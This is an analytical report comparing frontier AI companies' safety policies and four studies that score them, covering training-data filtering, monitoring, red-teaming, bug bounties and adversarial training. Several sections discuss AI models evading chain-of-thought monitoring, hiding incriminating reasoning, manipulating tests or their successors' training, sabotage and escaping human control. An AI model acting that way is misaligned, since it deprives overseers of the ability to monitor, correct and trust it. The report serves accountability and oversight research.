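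In its privacy notice on model training, Anthropic lists its sources as web pages, datasets it buys or obtains from others, printed texts, some material from users, and data it generates itself. The user material includes conversations people have agreed to share and conversations flagged for breaking the company's usage rules. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, obeys robots.txt and does not enter password-protected pages or get around the puzzles sites use to keep out bots.

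A website owner can check much of this against the site's own logs, as long as the crawler identifies itself. Very few promises about training data are this easy to test. People in the UK and EU can also ask Anthropic for the personal data it processes about them, and the company promises to respond within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. It warns that requests about training data are complicated and that it may refuse some of them. These checks protect website owners and individuals, but nobody could use them to find out whether a model was trained on instructions for making a weapon.

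The notice has a section headed "Gathering and filtering training material", but that section doesn't describe any filter. In the next section, Anthropic says that it can remove repeated passages and randomise some sequences, which makes a model less likely to reproduce what it was trained on. Someone searching the company's documents for "filtering" could easily be misled by the heading.

OpenAI made a more specific statement when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In the model card, it reported that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pretraining data by reusing filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI had a particular reason to filter these models' training data, because anyone can download the models and run them without the company's monitoring or its filters on requests. Knowledge the models never learned stays missing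 after the download, unless someone trains it back in.

The card gave no figure for how much the filters removed or missed. Outsiders can download the models and test them on dangerous biology, which is a good check on the outcome. But a low score would not show that the filters caused it, or even that OpenAI ran them. And since the card covers only these models, OpenAI could drop the filters from its next one without breaking any promise.

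The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. Companies list their main datasets and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. For text collected from the web, large companies also name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken.

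An outsider could use the list of domains to check, for example, whether a large archive of biology papers was a major source. But the summaries are mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and most of the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts is legal to publish. A company could complete the whole template without revealing whether it had removed a paper on making a virus spread more easily.

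### Why developers say so little

Two of the reasons Anthropic gives for withholding information would apply to training data. The first is commercial. Anthropic may redact trade secrets and "technical details of our models and training methodologies" from a Risk Report. This concern is plausible because data is a large part of what makes one company's model better than another's. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though often only at a very high level.

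Security is the other reason. Anthropic says it redacted parts of its public Roadmap partly to avoid giving threat actors too much information about its current protections. The UK government worried that criminals could use audit techniques to find private information in large datasets. It wanted developers to share those techniques responsibly and securely store any dangerous material they found.

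Lawsuits must matter too, though Anthropic does not mention them among its reasons. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer facing claims of that size has an obvious motive to disclose only what it must about where its text came from.

Companies have good reasons to keep some details of their training data private. A full list of sources could invite lawsuits or help a competitor, and a list of removed documents would show attackers what to look for. A filter's miss rate is much less sensitive. A company could name the hazards it filters for, publish how many planted test documents the filter caught, and report what hazardous information the model could still produce after training, without identifying any sources. An attacker might learn from a high miss rate that the model was worth questioning,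 but they could also learn this by questioning the model.

For more sensitive information, the UK government suggested in 2023 that developers could give independent auditors privacy-preserving access to the training data, or a synthetic dataset with the sensitive information removed. Developers could share high-level results with the public and more sensitive ones only with regulators and auditors.

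Protected access to the real data is a more promising suggestion than the synthetic dataset, because an auditor looking for hazardous documents will not find them in a copy from which the company has already removed them. With protected access, an auditor could, for example, run a search on the company's own computers and take away only the number of matches, so that no text left the company. The auditor would still need proof that the company had trained on this dataset.

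Outside evaluators have usually had to work without such access. In August 2025 Anthropic described external evaluations of its models as running through an API, a software connection that gives evaluators black-box access to a model and no view of the data. By October 2026 Anthropic had committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. It had also set itself a deadline of 15 December to publish a proposal on how governments could support such access. The Roadmap does not specify whether "internal information" includes training data.

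## What the policies say about oversight and red-teaming

Of the nine common elements that METR identified in December 2025, only three appeared in all twelve policies.

| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
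| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

METR's list of elements has no separate entry for overseeing models or for red-teaming. It uses the word "oversight" under accountability, but there it means boards and outsiders watching the company rather than people watching a model. Red-teaming falls under two elements. Persuading a model not to refuse helps draw out its full ability, and attacking the filters around it tests its safeguards.

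The counts are also generous because they include any policy that addresses an element at all. For example, xAI is among the twelve with safeguards on deployed models, although it described its procedures as ones it "may utilize". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine elements. xAI lacked three: conditions for halting development, tests of models at full ability, and a timetable for testing.

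### Changes since METR's count

Anthropic's entries on halting would look weaker today because it has replaced its original promise to pause with promises to delay that depend on what competitors are doing. For example, it promises to delay if it has a model past its threshold for automated AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In cases its scenarios do not cover, it "would strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic used an essay to announce the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported in November, so the policy is a poor guide to when the company will stop.

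Anthropic now sets a schedule for reports instead of tests. Besides its regular Risk Reports, the company will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. It will also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed. Its commitment on testing effort is to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, which describes an attitude more than a method.

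METR found three risks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI also states there that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, it does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk enough.

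The older document still applies, since OpenAI calls it "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, so the document's stricter rule for models at that level now covers an actual model.

### Monitoring models in use

Anthropic's firmest promise about monitoring concerns misuse. The company says it "will maintain or improve" its protections against known chemical and biological weapons, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. It may replace one measure with another if the new set is at least as robust, and its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones it used. An inspector could check the classifiers by running the same attacks on the first and current versions, but Anthropic would have to supply both.

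An older Anthropic text, from October 2024, explains more clearly how these safeguards would work, though Anthropic called the plans non-binding. One set of classifiers would screen requests and answers in real time, and another would review the answers afterwards. In one possible set-up, a small, cheap model would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model.

A company can review past conversations only if it has kept them. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", and it wrote in its Roadmap that extending this to all customers would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. It set a goal of writing an internal report on the problem by 1 April 2026, and then either publishing a new goal or announcing that it would not. It finished the report on 29 March. According to Anthropic's archive of former goals, it announced on 5 May that it would not set a new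 goal, because a major project on data retention for certain future models was already under way.

So Anthropic did exactly what it had promised, and early. Outsiders still can't tell from this how much use of its models the slower kind of monitoring doesn't cover. Another goal, due on 1 January 2027, could be more informative. Anthropic wants a system that investigates coordinated misuse across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. It doesn't specify in the Roadmap entry how many attacks the system has to catch.

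OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the company's monitoring in the present tense. It says "We rely on a variety of techniques", including classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework, so this sentence may well bind the company in California. In a voluntary document, it would only describe current practice, which OpenAI could change. Either way, the sentence sets no standard, and it would remain true if OpenAI halved the number of human reviewers.

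OpenAI relies almost entirely on monitoring models after release to address harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to sway elections. It says this may be a better way to handle these risks than testing beforehand, and calls its approach exploratory. Relying on monitoring is defensible because an influence operation consists of many messages that each look harmless, but it means a model doesn't have to pass a test for this risk before release.

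### Monitoring inside the company

A badly behaved model could probably do the most damage inside the company that developed it. Models write much of the code there, and Anthropic notes that they could have the opportunity to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

Anthropic's policy only requires it to describe its monitoring in its Risk Reports and mention noteworthy changes. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic describes automated monitoring that works after the fact, including during training and tests, and measures that block an action before it takes effect, such as reviews of proposed code changes, classifiers, and sandboxes (closed computing environments that a model is not supposed to reach out of). Anthropic also evaluates the automated monitoring and lists its limitations. The policy did not require these evaluations, so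 Anthropic could leave them out of the next report and mention the omission as a change.

The timing of checks is looser for internal use than for public release. Under a Roadmap goal that it retired in October, Anthropic would complete an alignment assessment (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) before publicly releasing any significantly more capable model. For an internal model, it only had to finish the assessment "within a reasonable period" after deployment. Anthropic wrote that the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before the audit is complete. The candour is welcome, but if the main worry is what a model might do inside the company, the checks should come before internal use.

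Although that goal is gone, version 3.4 still lists "systematic alignment assessments" among the plans for models that can automate AI research, and the August report describes a review before internal deployment. Neither Anthropic's policy nor its current Roadmap sets a deadline in days for finishing an assessment.

OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. It says it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default, though it lists this under insider threats, next to staff screening. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, gives a fuller account in three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

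This kind of monitoring is expensive. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that has promised "monitoring" without saying how much could save much of that money by monitoring less, without visibly breaking its promise.

A measurement could supply the missing standard. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, proposes three public metrics for AI companies. One measures how well a company can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems, where an agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code. Anthropic published its own figures and wants outside evaluators to track them. It has not yet turned the metric into a commitment, for example by naming a level of oversight below which it would take agents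 offline.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its safety reviews, which had covered public launches, to include large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It made this change in version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads it may catch a model planning something it should not do. This works only while the reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model is really doing. Developers can make it less reliable, for instance by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks innocent, which may teach it to leave out the incriminating parts.

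Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires its models' reasoning to be readable. The main text of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't mention written reasoning. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines three risk tiers for loss of control, partly by how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. A Tier 2 model is roughly as good as a human expert at long tasks and can evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring its reasoning cannot reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

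OpenAI therefore treats unreadable or misleading reasoning as a warning sign, but it has not promised to avoid causing it. It also calls most of these tiers exploratory. Google DeepMind described its position as a research aim in February 2025. It said it was exploring automated monitoring to catch models that reason their way around human control, but did not expect this to be enough for much stronger models.

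A company could easily draft a commitment not to train a model on the content of its reasoning, or to disclose in the system card whenever it does. The first commitment would restrict training methods that might make a better product, which is probably why no company has included it in a safety policy.

### Human approval

The policies deal with human sign-off on the release of a model. The term can also mean that a person approves what an AI agent is about to do.

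Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and "will make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve it themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Requiring their approval in that case is sensible, because any company could use this argument to justify almost anything.

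OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This record would be useful to an auditor. The Frontier Governance Framework does not specify who gives final approval, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how the company governs deployment.

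Neither policy requires a person to approve an agent's risky actions, such as changing a monitoring system or deleting records. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, comes closer to addressing this. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under the new version, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

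The Model Spec is an awkward source of commitments because it sets out how the model should behave. If a model resists oversight, it violates the specification, but OpenAI has not broken its word. OpenAI's own commitment is to train its models to follow the specification, and a reader would want to know how often they do and what failure rate would stop a release. Placing models under human oversight also leaves open who oversees them and whether those people can keep up. The same is true of Anthropic's constitution, except that Anthropic has promised to keep the public text current.

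### Models that work against their developers

Only three of the twelve policies in METR's table, those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, named misalignment or loss of control as a separate risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added it. Meta's policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that deceived Meta's own staff would not trigger it unless the model also crossed one of those thresholds. Within this narrower scope, Meta made the bluntest promise of the five: "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk level and the company cannot reduce the risk.

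Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of independent action and subterfuge for serious sabotage to be plausible. For its own plans, Anthropic promises only to cover the subject in its Risk Reports. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely. The argument might draw on code review, restrictions on what models can access, internal monitoring, and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive.

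Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation, but says it cannot guarantee this for a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". The safeguards themselves are therefore in the non-binding column, while the binding column requires the company to write about them.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this leaves almost no meaningful commitment about releasing models. Anthropic has promised to make a good argument, and "They decide what is a good argument." That seems right about release decisions but less fair to the reports, because critics can dispute a published argument and Anthropic would miss a deadline if it skipped a report. But critics who find a flaw in the argument cannot make the company act on it.

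OpenAI's version 2 drew a similar complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted when that version came out, welcomes its attention to misaligned models in internal use, which the previous version had barely touched, but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. The sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work, and the reviewer concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

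In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The check would then happen before a model is finished, a period that hardly any existing promise covers. For now this is an aim. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

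xAI, meanwhile, offered a number. In the August 2025 version of its framework it would deploy a model only if it was dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can check this, which is more than one can say for most promises about misalignment. Unfortunately a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

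### Scalable oversight as a research programme

Neither company's policy promises scalable oversight or commits to any method for judging work that people cannot check. The term does not occur in the main text of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy or in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI made the best-known pledge on the subject outside its safety policies. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on supervising AI systems much smarter than people, and it disbanded the team doing this research the following May.

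Parts of the idea are already in use. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment, so a model is helping people judge a long technical argument about models, quite possibly including itself. The policy doesn't limit how much weight such a review may carry. Anthropic also plans to have AI search logs that no human team could read in full.

Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts carefully consider whether those systems have manipulated the key evidence. But this is also one of the industry recommendations that the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

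Companies have a fair excuse for the silence, since they cannot sensibly promise to apply a method that does not work yet. They could still promise to measure how good their reviewers are. For example, a developer could plant flaws in code written by a model and publish the share its engineers find with and without help from another model. If that share fell from one generation of models to the next, readers would know that the company was becoming less able to check the work, whatever it had promised about oversight.

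### Who attacks the models, and when

Companies use "red teaming" to mean both finding out what a model can do and attacking safeguards to see whether they hold. Anthropic's in-house group describes the first kind of work on its page, *Frontier Red Team*, where it says it tests systems to understand "the full extent of their current capabilities", mainly in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems.

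Testers should measure a model's abilities with its refusals and filters switched off, or they will underestimate what it can do. They need to test its safeguards on the version customers will get. If a company gave its red team only the finished product, it could honestly report that the team failed to get help with a weapon and still know little about what the model could do for somebody who stole the weights. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework specifies which version testers must have.

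OpenAI mentions red-teaming mainly as a way of measuring ability. Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs automated or otherwise easily repeated tests on it. When it then decides whether the model has reached a threshold, it also considers evidence such as red-teaming by human experts and expensive evaluations by third parties. The company rightly treats a single round of such tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, since later users will have more time and better tools. After an update, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests.

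OpenAI's wording is weaker on attacks on safeguards. The company says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and that may include stress-testing the safeguards of models near a new risk tier. OpenAI could release a model in its highest tier without asking any outsider to attack it and still keep this promise.

The ASL-3 protections Anthropic has to maintain include red-teaming of safeguards "for continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". This duty has no end date, which is better than a single test before release because attackers keep learning. Anthropic does this red-teaming with staff, outside bug bounty participants, and now the automated system that outdid those participants in October.

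Anthropic also tests its own oversight by deliberately training models to be misaligned and checking whether its alignment assessments catch them. This is one of the better ideas in these documents, because the testers know which models are misaligned. In October the company admitted that it had done this less extensively than it intended when it set the goal, and then retired the goal. The policy still includes "adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods" among its plans for models that can automate AI research.

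Neither company commits in its policies to how many people will attack a model, how many hours they will spend, or how many attempts they will make. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the testing will be serious or cursory. Anthropic partly made up for this by comparing the attackers with its bounty hunters, which measured them against other attackers instead of by hours worked.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says what red-team result would stop a release. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it calls the decision about thresholds "a holistic judgment", so no particular red-team finding determines the outcome. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would weigh a jailbreak discovered the day before a launch along with the other evidence. xAI did set a threshold in August 2025, saying that a model should answer fewer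 than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions put to it. But a fixed set of questions is a weak test of how a model would respond to an attacker, who will rephrase a question until it works.

There is a case for leaving some judgement in release decisions. Red teams nearly always find a successful attack, so a rule that any such attack blocks release would either stop all releases or discourage red teams from looking very hard. A company could avoid this by setting a severity threshold, such as a single method that reliably gets complete answers to most of a set of dangerous questions. Anthropic's bounties already use sets of questions, so it could build on those.

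Anthropic promises to discuss the effectiveness of each model's safeguards in its Risk Reports, parts of which may be redacted. OpenAI documents its results in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the EU's code of practice calls for, and publishes details in system cards. Neither company commits to reporting how many attacks succeeded.

The firmest promises about outside testers are newer than the policies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also mentioned the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the METR arrangement as voluntary and unilateral,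 and hopes to formalise such steps over time. Until that happens, Anthropic can end the arrangement without changing its safety policy, under which external parties run evaluations only "as appropriate".

### Bug bounties

The advantage of a bug bounty is that the attackers earn nothing by going easy on the product.

Anthropic names bug bounties among its ASL-3 protections, so it is in some sense obliged to run them. But it also says "Specifics may change" as long as the protections as a whole stay equally robust. An automated attacker has now matched or beaten hundreds of participants on biological weapons questions, so the company could argue that it no longer needs the participants. That result suggests it might be right about finding jailbreaks, but dropping the bounties would remove one of the few tests in which people outside the company carry out the attacks.

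OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions bounties as one possible source of evidence that safeguards work. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes bounty programmes for reporting security vulnerabilities in general, such as a flaw in a website, but does not say whether they cover jailbreaks.

### Adversarial training

Finding a jailbreak protects people only once the developer acts on it. A developer promising adversarial training would have to specify how soon after an attack it will retrain the model and how well the retrained model must resist attacks.

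Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes such a promise. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions adversarial training in its appendix of possible safeguards, as one way to make a model more robust to jailbreaks. Everything in that appendix is illustrative, and OpenAI gives no measure for adversarial training. The Frontier Governance Framework does not mention it.

Anthropic's closest text is its set of non-binding plans from October 2024. It said it would regularly update its classifiers with material from bug bounties, red-teaming and monitoring, and would respond to a new jailbreak with "rapid retraining, validation, and testing". If it could not fix the problem at once, it would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime. The plans cover retraining only the classifiers, not the main model. This may well be more practical, because a small classifier is quicker to retrain and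 a mistake in it does less harm to the product. But anyone who gets past the classifier, or steals the main model's weights, would have a model that has not been trained against the attack.

"Rapid" could mean hours or months. To make the promise checkable, the company would have to name a number of days. It would also have to test the retrained model or classifier on attacks not used in the retraining, because it may have memorised the old attacks and a slightly altered one could still work.

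In the table below, a duty is something a company says it does or will do, an option is something it may do, and a research aim is something it is working towards. The last column draws on the policy versions METR compared in December 2025 and on DeepMind's announcements from that year.

| Practice | Anthropic, policy 3.4 | OpenAI, both frameworks | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
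| Monitoring models in use | Duty: "will maintain or improve" protections | Duty without a standard: "We rely on a variety of techniques" | All three have safeguards on deployed models; xAI's are an option: "may utilize" |
| Monitoring inside the company | Duty to report: "will detail" its practices | Duty in part: "in some cases internally" | DeepMind: duty to review some large internal deployments |
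| Readable written reasoning | Silence | No duty; a danger sign is that a model can "evade chain of thought monitoring" | DeepMind: research aim |
| Human approval of releases | Duty: two officers "will make the ultimate determination" | Duty to give reasons: "We document a justification" | All three have some form of accountability |
| Safeguards against a misaligned model | Duty to report; on the risk itself, "cannot make guarantees" | Research aim: most tiers "remain exploratory" | DeepMind: "misalignment CCLs" (capability thresholds); Meta: silence; xAI: a pass mark for honesty |
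| Scalable oversight | Silence | Silence in the 2026 framework | Not among METR's nine elements |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | Duty without an amount: "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks" | Option: "may include" stress-testing | Not a separate element; DeepMind and Meta intend to test at full ability |
| Outside testers | Option: "as appropriate" | Option: "may solicit and obtain input" | Not a separate element |
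| Bug bounties | Duty, but replaceable: "Specifics may change" | Option: an example in an appendix | Not a separate element |
| Adversarial training | Silence; retraining of classifiers appears in "non-binding" plans | Option: an example in an appendix | Not a separate element |

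## Studies that score the policies from public documents

Since 2023 at least four groups of researchers have scored AI companies on their safety promises, working almost entirely from what the companies publish. Anthropic came first in three of the studies and a close second in the other, with scores of 82%, 80%, 34% and a C+.

### How the four studies worked

In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the answers that six companies gave the UK government in October 2023 with the practices it had suggested. They counted 42 practices under the government's nine headings and gave each company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet, and none otherwise. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

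This was a quick exercise with a lenient scale. A company judged to "maybe" meet all 42 practices would have scored 50%, ahead of Meta. Anthropic also had the advantage, since lost, of being the only one of the six with a published scaling policy. The three companies just behind it lost points mainly for not having one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House pledges, including Apple, which joined a year later. They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On red-teaming, the average was 35%, and six companies scored zero.

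The 53% average overstates how well the companies did, because some points were automatic. Four of the 30 questions concern watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, and companies that produce neither audio nor images automatically got those points. Without the four questions, the average falls to about 47%.

Two of the researchers answered every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. About half the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, which puts the real agreement roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges. The whole team then settled the disputed answers together. A single company can also change a result noticeably. The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17%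 and 23%, which differ only because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the table.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit concerned with AI risk management, scored twelve safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score runs from 0%, if the policy doesn't mention the subject, to 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. One caveat to G42's third place is that SaferAI helped to write its policy, as the researchers disclose.

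Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best mark that any of the twelve achieved on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. On governance alone, it would score 75% against a median of 20%, so good practice exists but most companies have not adopted it. On risk analysis, which includes saying how much risk is acceptable, it would score only 39% against a median of 17%. They suggest that some of the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

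The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the four. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. These include subjects well outside any safety policy, such as whistleblowing, lobbying and military work. Seven outside experts gave letter grades for the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's home page listed no newer edition on 2 December 2026.

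The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. Anthropic averaged 2.66, just below the 2.7 that equals a B-, and OpenAI averaged 2.28, just below the 2.3 that equals a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so it appears to have declined only because its average is 0.02 points short of that grade. One passage of the index still gives it a C+.

### Why Anthropic's results differ so much

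| Study | What the scorers read | Yardstick | Evidence up to | Anthropic | OpenAI | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Companies' answers to the UK government | 42 UK practices | October 2023 | 82% | 74% | Meta, 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | Anything the company had published | 30 questions from White House pledges | December 2024 | 80% | 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety policies only | 65 criteria from high-risk industries | Anthropic's version 2.2 (May 2025) | 34% | 33% | Cohere, 8% |
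| Future of Life Institute | Publications, news reports and a company survey | Seven experts' judgement on 37 indicators | June 2026 | C+ | C | Mistral, F |

The scores depend most on the standard used. Leading companies had already promised many of the UK government's practices when it wrote them down, so high scores were achievable. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They wanted to know how far the policies fall short of what people expect from a nuclear plant or an airline, so the scores were bound to be low.

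Stelling and colleagues also gave credit only for promises made in a policy. They gave none for a 2022 research paper in which Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (attacking a model to discover unfamiliar kinds of harm), because the company might have run the exercise once and stopped. Wang and colleagues did accept research papers as evidence, along with blog posts and model cards.

A company's rank can depend on how a study weights its categories. The SaferAI study weights its four groups equally, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because it scored 49% on governance to OpenAI's 35%. If governance is left out, OpenAI leads by about 33% to 29%. Equal weighting is reasonable, but so would be many other choices.

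The 34% score is for a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since completely rewritten, and even the newest study stopped collecting evidence a month before version 3.4 took effect.

For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel do the grading. The panel gave Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+. The same headings, applied about a year apart, can therefore produce 34% or a B-. Because they share material, the two studies don't independently confirm each other, although both rank Anthropic above OpenAI. They rank Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders.

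A reader can learn something from a company's position within one study, especially if the gap between companies is large, but little from a difference of a point or two. Percentages from different studies can't meaningfully be compared.

### One question in two studies

Wang and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues both asked whether outsiders attack a company's models. The results look contradictory.

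In the White House pledges, companies promised a red-teaming regime for major releases that would include "drawing on independent domain experts". Wang and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no question and looked for public evidence that each company had used such experts. Eight of the sixteen companies got the point: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI. Amazon and Microsoft did not, though both got the point for red-teaming by their own staff.

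The closest criterion in the SaferAI study is whether outsiders verify that a company's safeguards against misuse are good enough. OpenAI and G42 got the highest score, 25%, because both described an outside check but left themselves free to skip it. Anthropic got 10%. Its policy said it would seek outside input while developing and carrying out its assessments, which falls well short of letting someone else verify the result.

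Anthropic has full marks in one study and 10% in the other, and both scores can be right. By the end of 2024 the company had used outside red-teamers, but its policy did not require it to let them judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The first score is more useful for learning what happened before past releases, and the second for predicting what the company will do when a launch is urgent and testing is inconvenient. Neither score covers how hard the outsiders tried or what they found.

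### What the scores say about the three practices

Only the 2023 study treated **training data** as a separate subject. Anthropic, which scored highest overall, lost points mainly in this category. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought the company had misread the government's heading as referring only to users' data, since it did not describe how it audited its training datasets. Google DeepMind had a more concrete practice, requiring teams to submit a request to a dedicated data team before using data for research, including pretraining. These requests leave a record that an inspector could read. None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess their data and sharing the results of their own audits.

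The later studies can't show whether any of this has improved. The White House pledges did not cover the choice or filtering of training data, so Wang and colleagues had no question about it, and none of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators mentions it by name. Stelling and colleagues' examples of the safeguards they looked for include filters on requests, training a model to refuse, and monitoring of use, but not data filtering. A company that started removing dangerous biology papers from its pretraining data might therefore not score any higher in these studies.

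According to the institute's summary of Chinese law, binding rules in China require logs of where training data came from. DeepSeek may therefore have a legal duty about its data that goes beyond anything in the American policies, even though the panel failed it partly for having no published framework. An inspector could not tell from such a log whether the data was dangerous, but could use it as a starting point.

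The scores are lowest on **oversight**. Stelling and colleagues looked for measures that would give positive evidence that a highly capable model will not itself cause harm. The median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Most companies that address the subject describe research they plan to do.

The Future of Life Institute grades monitoring of models inside the company, and research on subjects such as scalable oversight, under "existential safety". Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in this domain, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. Panel members gave some credit for Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments but judged efforts like these "entirely inadequate". One objected that "detection is not prevention". This is a fair criticism of any plan that relies on detection alone, but it applies less to monitoring that can block an action before it takes effect,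 which Anthropic says some of its measures do. The grade also covers each company's general strategy and its support for outside researchers, so it does not measure monitoring alone.

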